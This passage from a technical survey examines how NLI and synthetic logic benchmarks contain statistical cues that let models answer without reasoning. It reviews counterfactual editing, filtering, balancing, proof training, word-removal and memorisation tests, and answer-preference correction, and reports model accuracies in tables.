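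The human check should catch most questions that fool the model only because they are ambiguous. An expert who then examined 500 questions per round found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable. Phang and colleagues found some evidence that the test is unfair to the model that served as the opponent. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored well below chance on the second and third rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. Since those models also did badly, the questions were not hard merely because of RoBERTa's peculiarities.

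### Small edits that change the answer

In *counterfactual editing*, people change an existing example just enough to give it a different answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, applied it to SNLI:

1. A worker receives an example and edits the question to fit each of the two other answers, leaving the context alone.
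2. In a separate task, a worker edits the context to fit each of the other answers, leaving the question alone.
3. Three other workers check each result.

For instance, "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" follows from a caption about an elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair. Changing "woman" to "person" in the caption makes the answer unknown.

Each original example thus becomes a group of five. Three share the original question but have different answers, so its wording no longer helps in guessing the answer. The two edited questions each occur with only one answer and can still contain cues. A guesser who saw only the questions and recognised every cue in those two would get both right but only one of the other three, scoring at most 3/5 = 60% on a complete group.

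Adding edited versions expanded the training set from 1,666 examples to 8,330. Kaushik and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on this set, and it scored 44.0% on unedited SNLI hypotheses. It scored 60.2% when trained on an equal number of unedited examples and 69.0% when trained on all of SNLI. The edits therefore made SNLI's cues harder to learn, though they did not remove them from the original test. For a BERT model that saw both sentences, training on the expanded set raised accuracy from 44.6% to 64.6% on examples with edited premises but lowered it by about four points on unedited examples.

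Those edited test examples came from the same process as the training data, so the gain might not carry over to other tests. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested RoBERTa on MNLI instead. It did no better when trained on the 8,330 edited and original examples than when trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples. It did worse with the edited set on a test that adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to every example. One possible reason is that edited copies repeat most of the original's wording. The edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one.

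*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found that editing had strengthened two existing cues. Questions with "not", "no" or "n't" were false even more often than before, and questions that shared most of their words with the context were true even more often. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but aren't false, a model trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for one trained on ordinary data.

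Their explanation is that people make only a few kinds of edit. If every edit replaces "eating" with "drinking", a model learns to watch verbs and may ignore that "two children" has become "three children". Joshi and He worked this out for a simple linear model. Suppose the genuine features and the spurious ones predict the answer equally well in the training data, and the edits change only a share s of the genuine signal. Training on the edited data then gives a larger error than training on unedited data if

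s < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77.

In this model, edits that cover only half of the relevant features do more harm than good. Similarly, on real data, a model trained only on edits that insert words scored 55.0% on edits that change a negation, compared with 69.3% after training on ordinary examples. With the number of examples fixed, adding more kinds of edit improved accuracy on MNLI.

The obvious remedy is to make the edits more varied, and Joshi and He suggest that language models propose them and people label them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) also uses language models to generate counterfactual examples. Edited examples are still useful for testing even where they are poor training data, because a model that ignores the changed word will give the wrong answer.

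### Generated examples, checked by statistics or by people

Designers can also use language models to add examples until the counts are even. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) trained generators on SNLI and MNLI and filtered the output with the z-test for proportions. The filter rejects a new example if it contains a feature already too strongly linked to the example's answer.

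Of the 90 questions with "not" in the earlier case, 60 were false, 15 true and 15 unknown. A filter of this kind would reject new false questions with "not" but accept true and unknown ones. Once it had accepted 45 more of each, all three counts would be 60, and z would fall from 6.7 to zero. Models trained on the filtered data did better than models trained on the original data across a range of separate tests.

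Such a filter can balance only the features on its list. AFLite works without a list, but the data it produces may still be unbalanced. Saxon and colleagues' audit showed that cleaned data can still contain strong cues.

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) added human revision in *WANLI*. They selected MNLI examples that were difficult for a model during training and used GPT-3 to generate new ones with similar patterns of reasoning. Crowd workers then revised and labelled the examples that passed an automatic filter. The final dataset has 107,885 examples, about a quarter as many as MNLI, but training on it instead of MNLI raised accuracy by 11 points on HANS and 9 on ANLI.

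The generator may introduce its own artefacts. Proebsting and Poliak found that GPT-4's unfiltered questions leaked more about the correct label than the crowd workers' did. Human revisers can correct a wrong label or an odd sentence, but someone who sees one example at a time can't notice that a phrase occurs thousands of times, which a count over the whole dataset would show.

Some recent work changes the training and leaves the data as it is. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) uses a small model to sort the training examples, much as a filter would, but keeps them all. When the main model trains on an example that the small model got right, the method mixes in part of the internal representation of an example with the same answer that the small model got wrong. This makes the usual cues less reliable. For a BERT model trained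 on MNLI, accuracy on a test from outside MNLI rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, while accuracy on MNLI itself stayed within half a point. The benchmark's test questions still contain all their cues, so a high score is no easier to interpret than before.

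## Training experiments that remove a feature or change the generator

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers train it on data with the feature removed, or test a trained model on problems from a different generator. Neither change affects the rules of logic, so a model that has learned them should do equally well.

### A BERT with hand-set parameters

Poor results on a new generator could simply mean that the model is too small for the task. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out for SimpleLogic by setting BERT's parameters by hand. Their version carries out *forward chaining*, which means applying every rule whose premises are known and repeating until nothing new follows:

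1. The first layer turns each rule into a list of numbers with three slots for premises and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code for a predicate and a truth value. If a rule has fewer than three premises, a dummy premise that is always true fills each empty slot. A fact becomes a rule whose premises are all dummies.
2. In each later layer, every premise slot receives the truth value of the conclusions that have the same predicate code. The result is at least 0.8 if one of those conclusions is already proved, and at most 0.2 otherwise.
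3. The layer adds up the three premise values to get s, and sets the conclusion's truth value to 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three premises are proved, s is at least 2.4 and the formula equals 1. If any premise is unproved, s is at most 2.2 and the formula equals 0. Each layer after the first performs one round of reasoning, and a BERT with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem that needs up to n − 2 rounds. The standard 12-layer model has enough layers for depth 10, and SimpleLogic stops at depth 6.

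### Training on one generator and testing on another

Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary BERT models on data from the rules-first and labels-first programs, with 80,000 examples per program at each depth from 0 to 6. They also trained a model on both datasets together and tested it on a variant of the labels-first data in which statements tend to have more alternative proofs.

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
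|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Labels-first variant | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Training on both datasets did not help with the variant, where accuracy at depth 6 was 55.2%. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that adding more kinds of training data would eventually produce a model that reasons correctly.

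The model trained on labels-first data does better on rules-first problems at depth 6 than at depth 2, probably because the mix of answers changes with depth. Figures in *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) imply that about 80% of answers in the rules-first test data are "true" at depth 0, 65% at depth 2 and 24% at depth 6. Always answering "false" would therefore score about 76% at depth 6, more than the model's 69.2%. The 95.5% in the first row is also less impressive against a baseline of 76% than against one of 50%.

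The model trained on rules-first data still scored 99.3% on labels-first problems of depth 2. It may have learned to follow a short chain of rules and to rely on statistics for longer ones.

### Removing the number of rules as a cue

Contexts with more rules prove more statements, so the number of rules helps predict the answer. To test whether BERT uses this cue, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rules-first data that meets three conditions:

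- At every number of rules, half of the answers are "true".
- The share of problems with each number of rules stays the same.
- The total number of examples stays the same.

Deleting surplus examples would satisfy only the first condition. In the original data, 92.7% of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules have the answer "true". Only about 170 have the answer "false", so balancing by deletion would leave 339 problems. Problems with 38 rules are almost balanced and would fall from 6,860 to 6,822. The number of 80-rule problems would therefore drop from a third of the number of 38-rule problems to a twentieth, and the model would see few large contexts in training.

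Zhang and colleagues generated about 5.6 million examples, ten times as many as they needed, and sampled from these. This took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. They balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the data, because going up to 110 rules would have required roughly 56 million examples. The cue therefore remains in problems with more than 80 rules.

Enström and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same settings. Both sets of results for depth 6 are below. "Balanced" means balanced for the number of rules.

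| Training data | Test data | Zhang and colleagues | Enström and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| Rules first | Balanced | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 57.3% | 50.0% |
| Balanced | Rules first | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| Balanced | Balanced | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Balanced | Labels first | 68.1% | 57.2% |

The model trained on unbalanced data lost 7.2 points on the balanced test, a loss that Zhang and colleagues attribute solely to reliance on the number of rules. The model trained on balanced data lost 2.6 points, although it had little opportunity to learn this cue, so the balanced test is probably a little harder for other reasons. The difference between the losses, 4.6 points, is a better estimate of the cue's effect. The replication gives a similar figure of 4.0 points.

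Balanced training also improved accuracy on labels-first problems, from 57.3% to 68.1%. A model trained on labels-first data scores 99.0% on them, so removing the cue closed about a quarter of the gap. The replication found a smaller gain of 7.2 points, and its balanced model did no better than the original study's unbalanced one, so results for deep problems evidently vary a lot between training runs. But both studies also found a gain of about six or seven points at depth 5, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

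### Training models to write out proofs

Enström and colleagues also tested whether a model relies less on cues if it learns from proofs. They used BART, a text-generating model about the size of BERT, in two ways. One version wrote a whole proof followed by the answer. The other chose one rule at a time. After each choice, a conventional program checked that the rule applied, added its conclusion to the facts and returned the updated problem to the model, until the model answered "true" or "false".

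The table gives average accuracy over all depths.

| Training data | Test data | BERT, answer only | Whole proof | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 98.5% | 84.5% | 99.99% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 84.7% | 75.2% | 99.99% |
| Balanced | Labels first | 87.5% | 83.2% | 99.99% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 75.0% | 80.6% | 99.87% |

The model still relied on shortcuts when it wrote whole proofs. The version trained on labels-first data scored 76.5% on rules-first problems of depth 6, almost exactly what it would have scored by always answering "false". It labelled only 3% of the true statements at that depth as true.

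The step-by-step version has an easier task because at each step it only has to find a rule whose premises are all among the known facts, and the total number of rules does not help with this. Its few errors had other causes. In one case, it proved that someone was "adorable" when the question asked whether they were "cute", probably because BART's earlier training on ordinary text led it to confuse the two words.

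The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working in steps. The step-by-step version used a separate program to track the facts and learned from almost four million individual steps. The whole-proof version learned from proofs produced by a different search method that works backwards from the question. Enström and colleagues suggest that the extra training examples explain part of the difference.

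### Adding near-copies with the opposite answer

Vompa and Tammet tried to weaken many cues at once by adding, for each problem, an altered copy with the opposite answer. To make a provable question unprovable in rules-first data, their program removes rules or facts until the proof fails. It usually replaces each removed rule with one that has the same conclusion but whose premises don't complete the proof. To make an unprovable question provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion. The original and altered contexts are almost the same size.

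| Feature | Correlation with provability, original problems | Altered copies | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | −0.070 | 0.030 |
| Number of rules that conclude with the question | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |

The correlations nearly disappear in the combined data because they have opposite signs in the two halves. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model could still use the cues if it learned to tell originals from copies. It would then answer "provable" for originals with many rules and "unprovable" for copies with many rules.

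They trained small eight-layer models on rules-first problems and tested them on labels-first ones. The effect of the altered copies depended on the rest of the training. For models that learned both to answer directly and to write out the steps, adding the copies raised the accuracy of direct answers by 7.1 points on problems of depth 6 or less. For models that learned only to answer directly, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, with an uncertainty of almost eight points either way. Training on the steps raised accuracy by 18.9 points on average, more than adding the copies did.

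Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that relies entirely on cues has nothing left to learn from once those cues are removed. If so, balanced data can remove the benefit of using a shortcut without making the correct procedure easier to learn.

### RobustLR without unknown answers

Sanyal and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on 50,000 RobustLR problems containing "and", "or" and "not". It scored 1.00 on new problems from the same generator, but its weighted F1 averaged 0.47 on groups made up of an original problem and its edited versions. T5-11B, the largest model they trained, reached 0.61, and three computer science students averaged 0.88 on a sample.

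The score of 0.47 is even weaker than it looks, because on the groups with an added "and" condition RoBERTa scored only 0.44, and a program that always answers "unknown" would score 0.42. That program has a precision of 4/7 and a recall of 1 for "unknown", so its F1 score for that label is 8/11, or 0.73. Weighting this by 4/7, the share of unknown answers, gives 0.42 overall. RoBERTa scored higher, 0.61, on the groups where the edit added an alternative with "or".

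Its mistakes were mostly on questions whose answer was "unknown", where it scored only 0.14 to 0.28, compared with 0.76 to 0.93 on questions whose answer was "true" or "false". It often answered as if a rule still applied when it no longer did.

In a control experiment, Sanyal and colleagues removed all questions labelled "unknown" from the training and test data. By their account, the remaining data had no statistical cue to learn. The retrained model scored 0.83 on the edited problems, still well below its score on ordinary problems, so they argued that cues in the data could not be the only reason for the failures.

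The equal numbers of true and false questions in each context still left room for cues that combine the question with the context. One such cue follows from the published sampling steps, which decide once for each statement whether it contains "not" and then use it in that form throughout the context. Suppose a context contains these two sentences:

- Charlie is tall.
- If Charlie is tall, then Erin is not kind.

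Without questions whose answer is "unknown", every question either repeats a provable statement or reverses it. For example, if "Erin is not kind" is provable, then "Erin is not kind" is true and "Erin is kind" is false. A program can therefore find the statement in the context that matches the question and answer "true" if "not" appears in both or in neither, and "false" otherwise. It would get every training question right without checking whether any rule applies.

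Judging by the published list of edits, this shortcut would also answer all the edited questions except the unknown ones. RoBERTa scored only 0.83, so it did not follow the shortcut consistently. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the model makes mistakes that the numbers of facts and rules in a context cannot explain.

The rise from 0.47 to 0.83 does not show how much harm the cues had done, because removing the unknown questions also made the test easier. In the remaining "and" examples, the added condition is always satisfied, so a model can ignore it. The original model already averaged roughly 0.85 on true and false questions, so leaving out the unknown questions would probably have raised its overall score by about as much without retraining.

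### DELTA_D's model on other data

Poulis and colleagues fine-tuned a DeBERTa model on DELTA_D, and it scored 99.7% on the test set. A version trained only on problems up to depth 3 still scored 98.5% at depth 5. To check whether the full model had merely adapted to the generator's settings, they generated 1,200 new examples, raising the probability of "only", as in "Anne likes only quiet people", from 0.33 to 0.70 and that of "or" from 0.50 to 0.80. The full model scored 99.6% on these examples.

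On ProofWriter, which uses some of the same words but comes from a different program, the results depended on the answer:

| Correct answer | DELTA_D with changed probabilities | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| False | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Unknown | 98.9% | 50.8% |

Changing the probabilities altered how often certain constructions appear, but the generator still made unknown questions in the same way, so any cue created by that method remained. The low score on ProofWriter's unknown questions led Poulis and colleagues to suspect that their model relied on words missing from the context, but they did not test this.

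A rule based only on words missing from the context is unlikely to explain all of the model's accuracy on unknown questions. One of DELTA_D's two vocabularies has 14 adjectives, 5 verbs and 8 names, and the other has 8 of each. With so few words, some random questions must happen to use only words that appear in the context, yet the model recognised almost all unknown questions in DELTA_D. It may have used the way the words were combined, or it may have reasoned correctly in some cases. Comparing its accuracy on unknown questions with and without missing words would help to separate these possibilities. Retraining the model with unknown questions built entirely from words in the context would be a stronger test.

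Poulis and colleagues also replaced the test set's names, adjectives and verbs with codes such as "C2". Accuracy averaged 95.3%, so the model did not depend much on particular words. Unknown questions again had the lowest score, at 84.1%. When they also replaced ordinary phrases with technical ones, such as "is subsumed by" for "if … then", accuracy fell to 58.5%. The model had never seen such phrases in training, so this drop is not evidence that it used a shortcut.

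### Easy and hard contradictions

In *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) studied the related task of deciding whether a set of English sentences is consistent. They generated problems in five restricted forms of English, with sentences such as "Every artist chases some beekeeper". For each form, they trained three models on 60,000 random problems, about half of them consistent. Average accuracy on new problems of the same kind ranged from 74% to 94%, depending on the form.

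Most contradictions in random problems are easy to find, so Schlegel and colleagues also trained models on contradictions that took an automated theorem prover at least 22 lines to prove. Averaged over the five forms of English, the results were:

| Test problems | Trained mostly on easy contradictions | Trained on hard contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, proof of at most 12 lines | 93% | 59% |
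| Contradiction, proof of at least 42 lines | 68% | 92% |
| Consistent | 70% | 67% |

Unsurprisingly, the models trained mostly on easy contradictions lost 25 points on hard ones. But the models trained on hard contradictions also did much worse on easy ones, although a model that had learned the logic would recognise both. In one form of English, they recognised only a third of the easy contradictions.

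The way the researchers selected the hard training set may have contributed to this. Consistent problems have no proof of contradiction, so a filter based on proof length can apply only to inconsistent ones. As a result, the training data contained no contradictions with short proofs, while the consistent problems remained a random sample. The models could do well by learning any difference between hard contradictions and random consistent problems, even one unrelated to logic.

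Schlegel and colleagues also constructed problems around a chain of sentences, in which reversing one sentence changes the answer:

| Contradictory | Consistent |
|---|---|
| Every artist is a beekeeper. | Every artist is a beekeeper. |
| Every beekeeper is a carpenter. | Every carpenter is a beekeeper. |
| Some artist is not a carpenter. | Some artist is not a carpenter. |

The two versions contain exactly the same words. The program then adds random sentences to hide the chain. A RoBERTa model trained on short chains scored 96% on a test that included longer ones, but only 54% on random problems in the same form of English. The constructed data covered every type of contradiction possible in that form, so missing types do not explain the failure. The model generalised to longer chains but still depended on how the program built the problems, even though differences between the two answers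 had been removed.

Gaps in coverage did lower accuracy in another case. A model trained on constructed problems with verbs such as "chases" scored 48% on random problems of that form. Adding the chain problems to its training data raised this to 88%. The original training set had contained only one type of contradiction, and the chain problems added others.

Richardson and Sabharwal's models scored above 90% on some hard problems with up to 70 variables when given more than 100,000 training examples, but this also depended heavily on how the researchers sampled the training problems. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) likewise draws its problems from near the satisfiability threshold, which it locates separately for each restricted form of English.

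### Models that were not trained on the benchmark

A model fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples can learn from them that, for instance, contexts with 80 rules usually have the answer "true". Its failure is therefore weak evidence about a model that sees only the test questions and has no labelled examples to learn from. The fine-tuned models in these studies were also small by 2026 standards.

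Fine-tuning can create the problem. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) studied theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what one person believes about another person's beliefs. Training language models on data with shortcuts made them generalise worse, whether the training used worked examples or rewards for correct answers. A language model grading the written reasoning scored models trained on one such dataset lower than models that were only told to reason step by step. The trained models' poor reasoning therefore did not show how the models reasoned before training.

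Vompa and Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion parameters on SimpleLogic-style problems, without training them on the task and with one worked example in each prompt. When Qwen 3 could write out its steps, it scored over 90% on both rules-first and labels-first problems up to depth 6. The fine-tuned BERT's failure to transfer between the two kinds of data is weak evidence of how a model used in this way would perform.

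Without written steps, the open models did much worse. Their accuracy on labels-first problems fell to about 50%, or chance, from depth 2 onwards. On rules-first problems it fell below 70% beyond depth 2. The models could not have learned the link between the number of rules and the answer from this benchmark's training labels, but they may have learned other shortcuts elsewhere. For example, a model might tend to answer "provable" when the question is the conclusion of many rules. That shortcut would work much better on rules-first data. Labels-first problems may also simply have been harder for the models. Separating these explanations would require changing the number of such rules while keeping the correct answer the same.

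## Tests of language models on altered and newly written questions

A large language model that has not been trained on a benchmark's labelled examples can still answer correctly without reasoning. Its training text may have contained the test questions or information about whether a statement is true, or it may tend to give the same answer whatever the question. Researchers alter existing questions or write new ones to distinguish these possibilities from reasoning.

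### Word overlap in earlier models

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced the HANS test in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "true" whenever every word of the question also occurs in the context. This rule fits 2,158 examples in MNLI's training set and fails on 261. In 133 of those 261, the context contains a negation that the question lacks, so a model could answer them correctly by using a second shortcut based on negation.

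HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs written from templates. Every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but the first entails the second in only half of the pairs. For instance, "The actor was paid by the judge" doesn't entail "The actor paid the judge". Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, answered "true" almost every time, so they were nearly perfect on the pairs with entailment and mostly scored below 10% on the others.

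Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined lower levels of word overlap. They trained BERT on MNLI and measured how its accuracy on SNLI varied with the share of the question's words that also occur in the context.

| Share of words in the context | Accuracy when the answer is "true" | Accuracy when it is "false" or "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
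| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

BERT is strongly biased towards "true" only at full word overlap, and at low overlap the bias reverses. Part of the drop in accuracy on true questions at low overlap may occur because those questions are harder. "People are outside" shares no words with "A couple sits in the grass", so answering correctly requires knowing that couples are people and that grass is usually outdoors. Three training methods meant to reduce bias helped at full overlap but not at low overlap.

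Before any training on the task, BERT showed no preference for either answer, but a few training examples were enough to create one. Large language models tested without such training might therefore avoid this shortcut, but they could still use others.

### Removing whole classes of words

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed whole classes of words, such as nouns, from benchmark examples and tested eight large language models on what was left. Without nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a", and "The pets are sitting on a couch" becomes "The are sitting on a".

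To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each model retained:

R = 100 × (s_altered − c) / (s_intact − c),

where s is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, or 1/3 with three answers. OLMo 3 32B, a model whose training text is public, scored 90.8% on intact MNLI examples and 73.3% without nouns, after a correction for answer preference. It therefore retained (73.3 − 33.3)/(90.8 − 33.3), or about 70%, of its above-chance performance.

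| Model | MNLI without nouns, R | ANLI without nouns, R |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, reasons before answering | 43% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly retained 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Grok 4.7 retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI, but it was the only reasoning model, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 examples per task.

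The gap between MNLI and ANLI doesn't prove that the models used shortcuts. Removing nouns leaves some real evidence, such as the conflict between "running" and "sitting". ANLI also depends more on specific details than MNLI does. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed numbers instead of nouns, the four open models retained 96% to 98% of their original scores on MNLI but 65% to 71% on ANLI.

### Checking for memorised questions

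MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognised its examples even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- They hid a word and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. When the word appeared nowhere else in the example, the model guessed it about as often for ANLI as for MNLI.
- They measured how probable the models found the least likely words in each example. OLMo 3 32B gave its highest scores to the first two rounds of ANLI, probably because their contexts come from Wikipedia. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.
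- They searched an earlier version of OLMo's training text for 13-word sequences from the examples. They found 72% and 71% of the contexts from ANLI's first two rounds, compared with 21% of MNLI's. They found only 1% to 4% of the longer questions from either benchmark.

If familiarity with the contexts explained the results, the models should have retained more on ANLI than on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared examples whose contexts the search had found with examples from the same dataset whose contexts it had not. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, when chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions. The search would have missed reworded copies, and the training text of most of the other models is not public.

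They then tested the alternative explanation, that cues in the questions helped. They split the MNLI examples into easy and hard ones with a hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy examples than on the hard ones. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not", "no" and "never", it lost more on the easy ones. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, but the other models mostly did not. With nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy examples than on the hard ones.

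### New questions with and without cues

The most direct test used 368 new examples that none of the models could have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took most of the contexts from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote questions about these contexts in two styles. For the *MNLI-style* questions, they followed MNLI's instructions and saw examples from its training data. For the *cue-free* questions, their instructions ruled out well-known cues, such as negation in false statements. Fourteen volunteers checked the answers, leaving 168 MNLI-style examples, 148 cue-free ones and 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

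A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style questions and 41.9% on the cue-free ones, so the instructions had removed many cues but not all. The table shows how much of their above-chance performance the models retained.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI-style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI-style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
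| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models retained more on the MNLI-style examples (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free examples. Memorisation can't explain either result, because the examples were new.

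The reversal is weaker evidence for cues than it looks, because removing "not" can also change the correct answer. If a council approved a plan, "The council did not approve the plan" is false, but keeping only the nouns and verbs leaves "council did approve plan", which suggests a true statement. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore lose accuracy. This affects the MNLI-style examples more, since 39% of their false questions contain a negation word, compared with none of the false cue-free questions.

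A comparison within the MNLI-style examples avoids most of this problem, because it leaves "not" in place. When nouns were removed, the models lost 11 to 28 points less on questions the hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly than on the others. The difference was statistically clear for seven of the eight models.

The models scored 93% to 98% on intact examples without the usual cues, so they can draw the inference without them. The experiments show that cues help models when words are missing, but not how much models rely on them given the full text.

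Most of the new examples had only one volunteer's label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free questions were also longer, so the two styles differed in more than their cues.

### Preference for one answer

Altering text can make a model favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI examples without nouns, compared with 52% of intact ones. Measured by raw accuracy, it retained 22% of its above-chance performance, but this figure understates how well it could still tell the examples apart.

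Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by *recentring* the scores. For each answer, they calculated the model's average score over all examples and subtracted it from the score in each example. The model's answer was then the one with the highest remaining score. An invented case with three questions shows the effect:

| Correct answer | Raw scores: true, unknown, false | Scores after recentring | Answer before → after |
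|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3, 4, 1 | 1, −1, −1 | unknown → true |
| Unknown | 1, 6, 1 | −1, 1, −1 | unknown → unknown |
| False | 2, 5, 4 | 0, 0, 2 | unknown → false |

The average scores are 2 for "true", 5 for "unknown" and 2 for "false". Before recentring, the model answers "unknown" to all three questions and gets one right. Afterwards, it gets all three right. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recentring raised the retained share on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

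Recentring doesn't use the correct answers, but it works best when they are roughly balanced. If 90% of the correct answers were "unknown", a preference for "unknown" would be partly justified, and recentring would remove it.

An older result shows how much a preference for one answer can distort average accuracy. Poulis and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the version of DELTA_D with codes for words and technical phrases. Without worked examples, it was right on 100% of the unknown questions but only 0% to 4% of the true and false ones at depths 1 to 5. It must have answered "unknown" almost every time. The model could write only about a word, so it couldn't write out its reasoning. With nine worked examples, it was right on 46% to 66% of questions at those depths.

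GPT-4 averaged 20% without examples because the correct answer was "unknown" in only one of the seven equal groups of questions. With the same accuracy on each answer, it would have scored about 38% if "unknown" had been correct for a third of the questions. Readers need the accuracy for each answer to see how the mix of questions affects the average.

The problem also affects newer models. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 2,880 logic problems with equal numbers of true, false and unknown answers. The table shows the share of each type that each of five of the eight models and settings tested got right.

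| Model | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.4% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 99.1% | 90.3% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 98.0% | 67.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 77.1% | 11.9% | 92.0% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% overall but answered "unknown" to 87.7% of the questions whose correct answer was "false". Zheng and colleagues suggest that models try to derive the conclusion directly and answer "unknown" when they can't, even if the context contradicts the conclusion.

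The lower accuracy on false questions could also come from their form as well as from their answer. The generator builds each true question as an if-then statement and negates that statement to make the false one. In the published examples, a true question says that if a food item is served hot, it is not sour. A false one says that some animal builds nests, has no stripes and has webbed feet. To answer "false", a model must show that no such animal can exist. A model trained on the benchmark could also use the difference in form as a cue, even though the three answers are equally frequent.

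Models are less likely to succeed by guessing when they must also give a proof. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.23 with proofs required to 0.51 when it only had to answer yes or no. If the two answers are about equally common, random guessing would score about the same as GPT-4o did without proofs. Stronger models gained less, partly because they were already close to the maximum score.

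### Needless "unknown" answers and negation

A model may answer "unknown" because the context leaves a statement open or because the model failed to work out the answer. Huang and colleagues measured the second case on FOLIO by counting how often models answered "unknown" when the correct answer was "true" or "false". GPT-5.2 did this on 41.5% of such questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 72.6%. The models received the problems as logical formulas and could not write out their reasoning.

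Huang and colleagues corrected some of these errors by using the rule that negation swaps "true" and "false" but leaves "unknown" unchanged:

1. Ask about the statement and its negation. If one answer is "true" and the other "false", accept them.
2. If either answer is "unknown", ask again and tell the model to give a definite answer unless a specific fact is missing.
3. If only one side now has a definite answer, use the rule to fill in the other.
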